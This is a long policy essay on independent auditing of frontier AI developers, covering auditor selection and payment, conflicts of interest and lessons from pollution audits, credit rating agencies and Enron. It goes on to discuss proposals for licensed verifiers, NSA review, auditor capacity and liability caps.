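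Delay is a harder objection, because it can harm safety as well as business. A hospital might wait months for a model that is better at finding flaws in its network, while criminals use a foreign model that nobody has assessed. Fixed deadlines for assessors and an exception for urgent repairs would help. But if every release needed a certificate, a shortage of assessors would pressure officials to either approve models hastily or postpone the law, as the EU did for medical devices.

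The companies a standard governs may also have too much influence over it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard, along with universities and government bodies. In Europe, a complaint to the European Ombudsman questioned the transparency of the committee that writes the AI standards and the range of experts on it. Companies have to take part because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but they shouldn't make the final decision. The Commission's review before a standard gains legal effect is a useful safeguard, and Brundage and colleagues want government to have final approval of standards for frontier audits.

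Regulators can already reasonably presume that a certificate holder meets narrow requirements on which assessors can agree, such as keeping test records or controlling access to model weights. But a certificate that a model is safe enough to release should count only as evidence until separate teams can examine the same model and usually reach the same answer.

Legislators who want a check before release could already require a developer to give the regulator its audit report 30 days before launching a major model, and let the regulator block the launch if the report revealed a serious danger. If the regulator did nothing, the developer could go ahead, but the law should state that the regulator's inaction does not count as approval.

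## Who should carry out the audits, and who should pay?

A regulator that reads an audit report before a launch depends on the auditor who wrote it. In most current arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire them again. Suppose a developer that wants to launch next month can choose between two firms, one that has failed a third of its past clients and one that has failed almost none. The developer has a good reason to pick the lenient firm. That firm can win more and more of the work without anyone taking a bribe.

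AEF-1 requires that an auditor's fee not depend on the result, but this only partly removes the conflict of interest, because the auditor still wants the next contract. AI evaluators also want access to the next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Companies can influence an audit's questions as well as its conclusions. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) describes a "cooperative audit" in which Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, helped frame its auditors' questions.

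### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which introduced private pollution audits for industrial plants in 1996. The plants chose and paid their auditors. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator asked researchers to help reform the system, and Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year field experiment in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat.

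Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, auditors were assigned to plants by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers returned to a sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from the research network behind the trial. The plants then cut their emissions by 28%, with most of the reductions coming from the worst polluters. Some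 auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better incentives improved reporting even when the auditor was the same.

This is much stronger evidence than the ISO 14001 studies provide, because the lottery rules out selection as an explanation. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the pool, the repeat checks or the bonus. The plants also had a regulator that could punish them once it knew the truth, and an honest report on an AI developer may achieve less if nobody can act on it.

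The repeat checks worked because a second engineer can measure the concentration of particles in smoke. An AI regulator could similarly check whether a promised test took place or how often a model's safeguards failed. An auditor who judged a safety case too generously would be harder to catch, because two honest auditors might disagree about the same case.

Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in 2015. Its software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them, and plants pay a fixed fee.

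### Rating agencies and Enron's accountants

Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to grade them. Many investors could buy only securities with high grades. If one agency refused to give the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

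The credit rating agencies had government recognition and long reputations to protect. Neither was enough to keep their ratings reliable, because the fees arrived immediately and the losses came later. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle government lawsuits over its ratings, years after earning the fees, and stayed in business. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign agencies to rate these securities, but the final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which never introduced such a system.

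In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Andersen would have put both payments at risk by challenging Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, lost its clients and closed its audit business the next year.

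Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB sets auditing standards, registers audit firms and can fine or ban them. It inspects the work of the largest firms every year and of the others at least once every three years. Public companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its standards.

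There is reasonable evidence that inspection helps. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect audit firms in their countries, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux to compare auditors who faced inspection with similar auditors who did not. Those who faced it were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The problem has not gone away, however. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed. (They choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.)

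The inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG hired people from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and used them and a contact still working there to learn which of its audits the board would inspect. It paid $50 million to settle the case in 2019. If an auditor of AI models knew in advance which of their tests an inspector would repeat, the inspection would reveal very little.

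### Changing who chooses and who pays

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for AI evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The sums would be small. If frontier developers had a combined revenue of $50 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $25 million a year, about twice the minimum total cost of giving a dozen developers one level 2 audit each.

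Paying auditors from a pool does little good if developers still choose them, because an auditor that loses a client also loses its share of the pool. The way auditors are paid and the way they are chosen have to change together, as they did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also list insurers, large business customers and regulators as possible payers, but they recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on which works. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

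The usual objection to letting a regulator assign auditors is practical. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that public appointment adds bureaucracy, which could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. It also notes that an appointed auditor can have a conflict of interest if she sells the developer other services. A developer might also reasonably refuse to show its model weights to a firm with poor computer security. The regulator could check each firm's security before it enters the assignment lottery, and let a developer reject an auditor only for a stated conflict of interest or security problem.

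Rotating auditors protects against their growing too friendly with a client, but it also loses the knowledge of the company that they build up each year. METR spent about 11 weeks on its review of Anthropic's progress, and a new team would have had to spend some of that time learning how the company works. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years but lets the firm stay, which seems a sensible compromise for AI. A fixed three-year term would also help, because the developer couldn't dismiss the auditor after one unfavorable report.

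Cooling-off periods are harder to apply in a field this small, because many of the people who know how frontier developers work have worked for one. Miles Brundage, for example, was a policy researcher at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates independent audits, as Fortune (2026) reported. Many experts also own shares in developers, which they can't easily sell while the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who recently left the developer could still do a narrow technical task under another person's direction. This is more workable than a complete ban, but the former employee may be the only one who understands the evidence.

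Some accounting rules would not suit AI audits. Other professions often doubt an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI audit firm would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%. If there are only a dozen frontier developers and each hires one firm, at most one specialist firm could meet that limit. Other firms would need substantial work outside frontier AI, or the limit would have to be higher.

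### Should auditors compete for clients?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose that companies buy their regulation from competing private firms. They argue that legislators can't turn their aims into technical rules fast enough, and that industry standards leave decisions about values to people nobody elected. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes regulation must achieve, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks, and license private regulators that could show they achieve them. Every bank would have to hire one of these regulators.

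Besides auditing, these firms could write rules, monitor their clients continuously and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools for this, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. They doubt that governments would build such tools. A private regulator could also operate in many countries, with a licence from each.

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, promotes a related system based on licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards, competing IVOs verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom also supports the FRONTIER Act, which would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. In a statement, Fathom praised the bill for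 setting one public standard while allowing verifiers to improve their methods, and for letting the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that this would repeat the mistakes of the rating agencies, with IVOs offering the least safety the government allows and competing on speed and cost. Buyers of a building usually want a strict fire inspection because a fire could kill them, but buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since much of the harm could fall on other people.

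*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, answered part of this before Scholl wrote. It says that private regulators would not compete on how well they protect the public, because each would have to achieve the government's required outcome to keep its licence. Scholl's prediction is compatible with that claim. Competition on cost is useful among private regulators that achieve the required outcome, provided the government sets it high and officials can tell when a regulator misses it, but if officials can't tell, missing it is the cheapest way to compete.

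Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. A simple lottery would do so, but a regulator could instead give more assignments to auditors whose findings held up when another team repeated their work. Auditors would then compete to be accurate, much as the Gujarat auditors did for their bonuses, and developers' preferences would not affect how much work each auditor got.

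Scholl also rejects Freedman's hope that independent verifiers could insulate technical facts from political decisions. He observes that vaccines are safe and that the evidence has not kept them out of politics. He is right that an IVO's report wouldn't end a political argument about AI. But it could still give officials better information than the developer's own report, so this objection is weaker than the one about incentives.

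### Should the government do the checking itself?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of AI models. He says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November 2026, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA each covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and planned use, before its first release or after a substantial modification.

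The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

This approach removes the auditor's need to please a client. The NSA also has classified knowledge of how foreign governments attack computers, which no private tester could get without a clearance. But an intelligence agency is poorly placed to notice some sources of danger, such as a company's habit of ignoring its own safety staff. And because the NSA looks for software flaws to use in spying, it may not want every flaw that a model finds to be repaired.

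Britain is the best evidence that governments can hire enough experts, which supporters of private verification doubt. According to Brundage and colleagues, its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, though authorisation alone does not provide money.

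A government can hire good evaluators if it pays for them, but Britain's institute studies models and does not license them. A reviewer with a legal deadline needs enough staff for its busiest month. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and the NSA had staff to review only three, Gottheimer's deadline rule could let the other two models launch without a complete review.

Private auditing would still require the government to hire experts to judge the auditors. But a licensing office would need fewer experts than an agency that did every review itself, and this is probably the strongest practical argument for using private firms.

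### Who has the staff?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. These numbers may have grown since, but at that size, about a third of Apollo's staff would have been on its six-person team at OpenAI.

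| | Government evaluators | Specialist evaluation groups | Accounting firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strongest on national security | Strongest on testing models | Strongest on records, controls and reporting |
| Independence | No fee from the developer, but open to political pressure | Need developers' cooperation, and sometimes their money | Rely on client fees and often have other business with developers |
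| Access | Can have legal powers and clearances | Mostly what the developer agrees to | Set by contract, with long experience of confidential records |
| Capacity | More than 100 technical staff in Britain, far fewer resources in the United States | A few dozen people at the best-known groups | Very large workforces, but few known specialists in frontier AI |

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that auditing does not lack technical talent. They say METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the major audit firms already have much of it, and argue that a legal requirement would create steady work and attract more people. Yet they also write that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the developers. The two claims are consistent only if a new market can draw many of those people out, but developers can afford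 to pay them more to stay.

A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of auditors depends on the level of assurance. If a level 2 audit takes ten people six months, auditing a dozen developers once a year would occupy 60 people full time. That is feasible, though it would leave fewer people for research. If a level 3 audit needed a permanent team of 20 at each developer, that would take 240 people, or most of the field. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect that auditors could soon cover the lower levels broadly but not the highest ones. They suggest training academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and would benefit from the income.

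The large accounting firms have enough people to expand quickly. The Malackowskis, writing in The Korea Times, expect the firms to hire technical specialists fairly easily but to have more trouble fitting the specialists' work into their auditing methods. They say the specialist groups know how to test models but don't normally audit compliance, and often have research relationships with developers. Accounting firms also have commercial ties to developers. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte said in 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

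A joint team is the obvious solution. In the hospital audit, an accounting firm could check the release records while a specialist group attacked the simulated networks. One lead auditor should sign the report and take responsibility for all of it, because otherwise each firm can blame the other for a gap between their parts. It is less clear who should accredit such teams. The professionals Groves and colleagues interviewed supported accreditation but disagreed about who should provide it.

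A shortage of auditors could also protect the largest developers from competition. Amuse on X, a political newsletter, compares the shortage to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A developer with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer and wait, but a laboratory with 12 engineers may run out of money. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits, and this support makes some opponents more suspicious.

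The FRONTIER Act's sponsors can fairly reply that the bill's spending thresholds would normally exempt a laboratory with 12 engineers. The bill would also require GAO to report every year on whether assessors have enough capacity and whether new ones can enter the market. The newsletter accepts that the bill is tiered but argues that a yearly report comes too late if a few firms already control the work. It recommends that assessors publish waiting times and give written reasons when they reject a model, and that Congress consider letting developers take valid evidence to a new assessor. These safeguards are inexpensive, but a developer that changes assessors should have to transfer its full file so that it can't leave unfavourable evidence behind.

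### What if the auditor is wrong?

A developer might sue an auditor whose critical report drove away customers, and victims might sue one whose favourable report helped a dangerous model reach the market. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million for an audit and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment. The expected loss equals the whole fee, leaving nothing to pay staff. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would therefore refuse to assess the most dangerous systems, where an independent opinion is most useful.

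Complete immunity from liability would remove one of the auditor's reasons to be careful, and the FRONTIER Act gives licensed IVOs nearly that much protection. A liability cap is a better compromise. German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence. An AI law could set a similar cap, require auditors to insure up to that amount, and remove the cap for serious misconduct. The developer should remain liable for damages above the cap, so that victims still have someone to sue.

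Brundage and colleagues also propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who meet stated conditions. The hospital auditor might want to test whether the developer notices a criminal who spreads an attack over 30 ordinary accounts. If she tells the company which accounts are hers, staff may watch them more closely than they would watch a real criminal's, but if she keeps them secret, she may break the terms of service, lose her accounts and be threatened with a lawsuit. A safe harbour would protect her from suspension and legal action, provided she followed disclosed rules, reported her findings responsibly and didn't misuse any data. A developer could promise this in a contract now, without waiting for a law.

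Some proposals would also protect the developer. The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that the industry could unite behind a federal standard that would shield developers from most legal liability, according to a news report in the California State Senate's *In The News*. Fathom proposes a milder version, offering "legal clarity" in return for verification. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. A developer with such a shield would care much more about passing the audit than about whether its model was safe.

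### Would anyone notice a lenient auditor?

Scholl doubts that the government would remove bad auditors, which supporters of licensing rely on it to do. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The same could happen in AI. If three licensed IVOs split the work equally, revoking one licence would leave a third of the largest developers without a verifier. Officials would be reluctant to do that unless the failure was very serious.

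Smaller penalties would be easier to use. A regulator could fine the firm, suspend the individual who signed the report, or give the firm no new clients for a year. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to act early against developers too, so it can press a company to close a gap in its safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

Knowing when to impose any penalty is even harder. Hadfield and Clark's plan works best where harm is frequent and easy to count. If a private regulator let a bank's rate of fraud double, the government could see it in the figures within months. Suppose instead that a careless AI auditor let the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise from 0.1% to 1%. There would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Her record would then look perfect, and she would probably have more clients than stricter auditors.

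A licence that depends on real-world outcomes will therefore discipline auditors well for common harms, such as leaks of customer data, but poorly for rare disasters. Rating agencies were similarly shielded from discipline before the 2008 financial crisis, when defaults on their top-rated securities were rare.

The repeat checks in Gujarat didn't depend on anyone getting ill from the smoke. An AI regulator could likewise have a second team redo part of an audit, without telling the first auditor which part. With the developer's help, it could also plant known faults, such as a missing test record or a switched-off filter. If it planted 20 faults, an auditor who normally misses 5% would miss one on average, and an auditor who normally misses 30% would miss six. The regulator could learn of such a difference within a year and act on it. But it could plant only the kinds of fault it had already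 thought of, so it would still need people who are good at imagining new ones.
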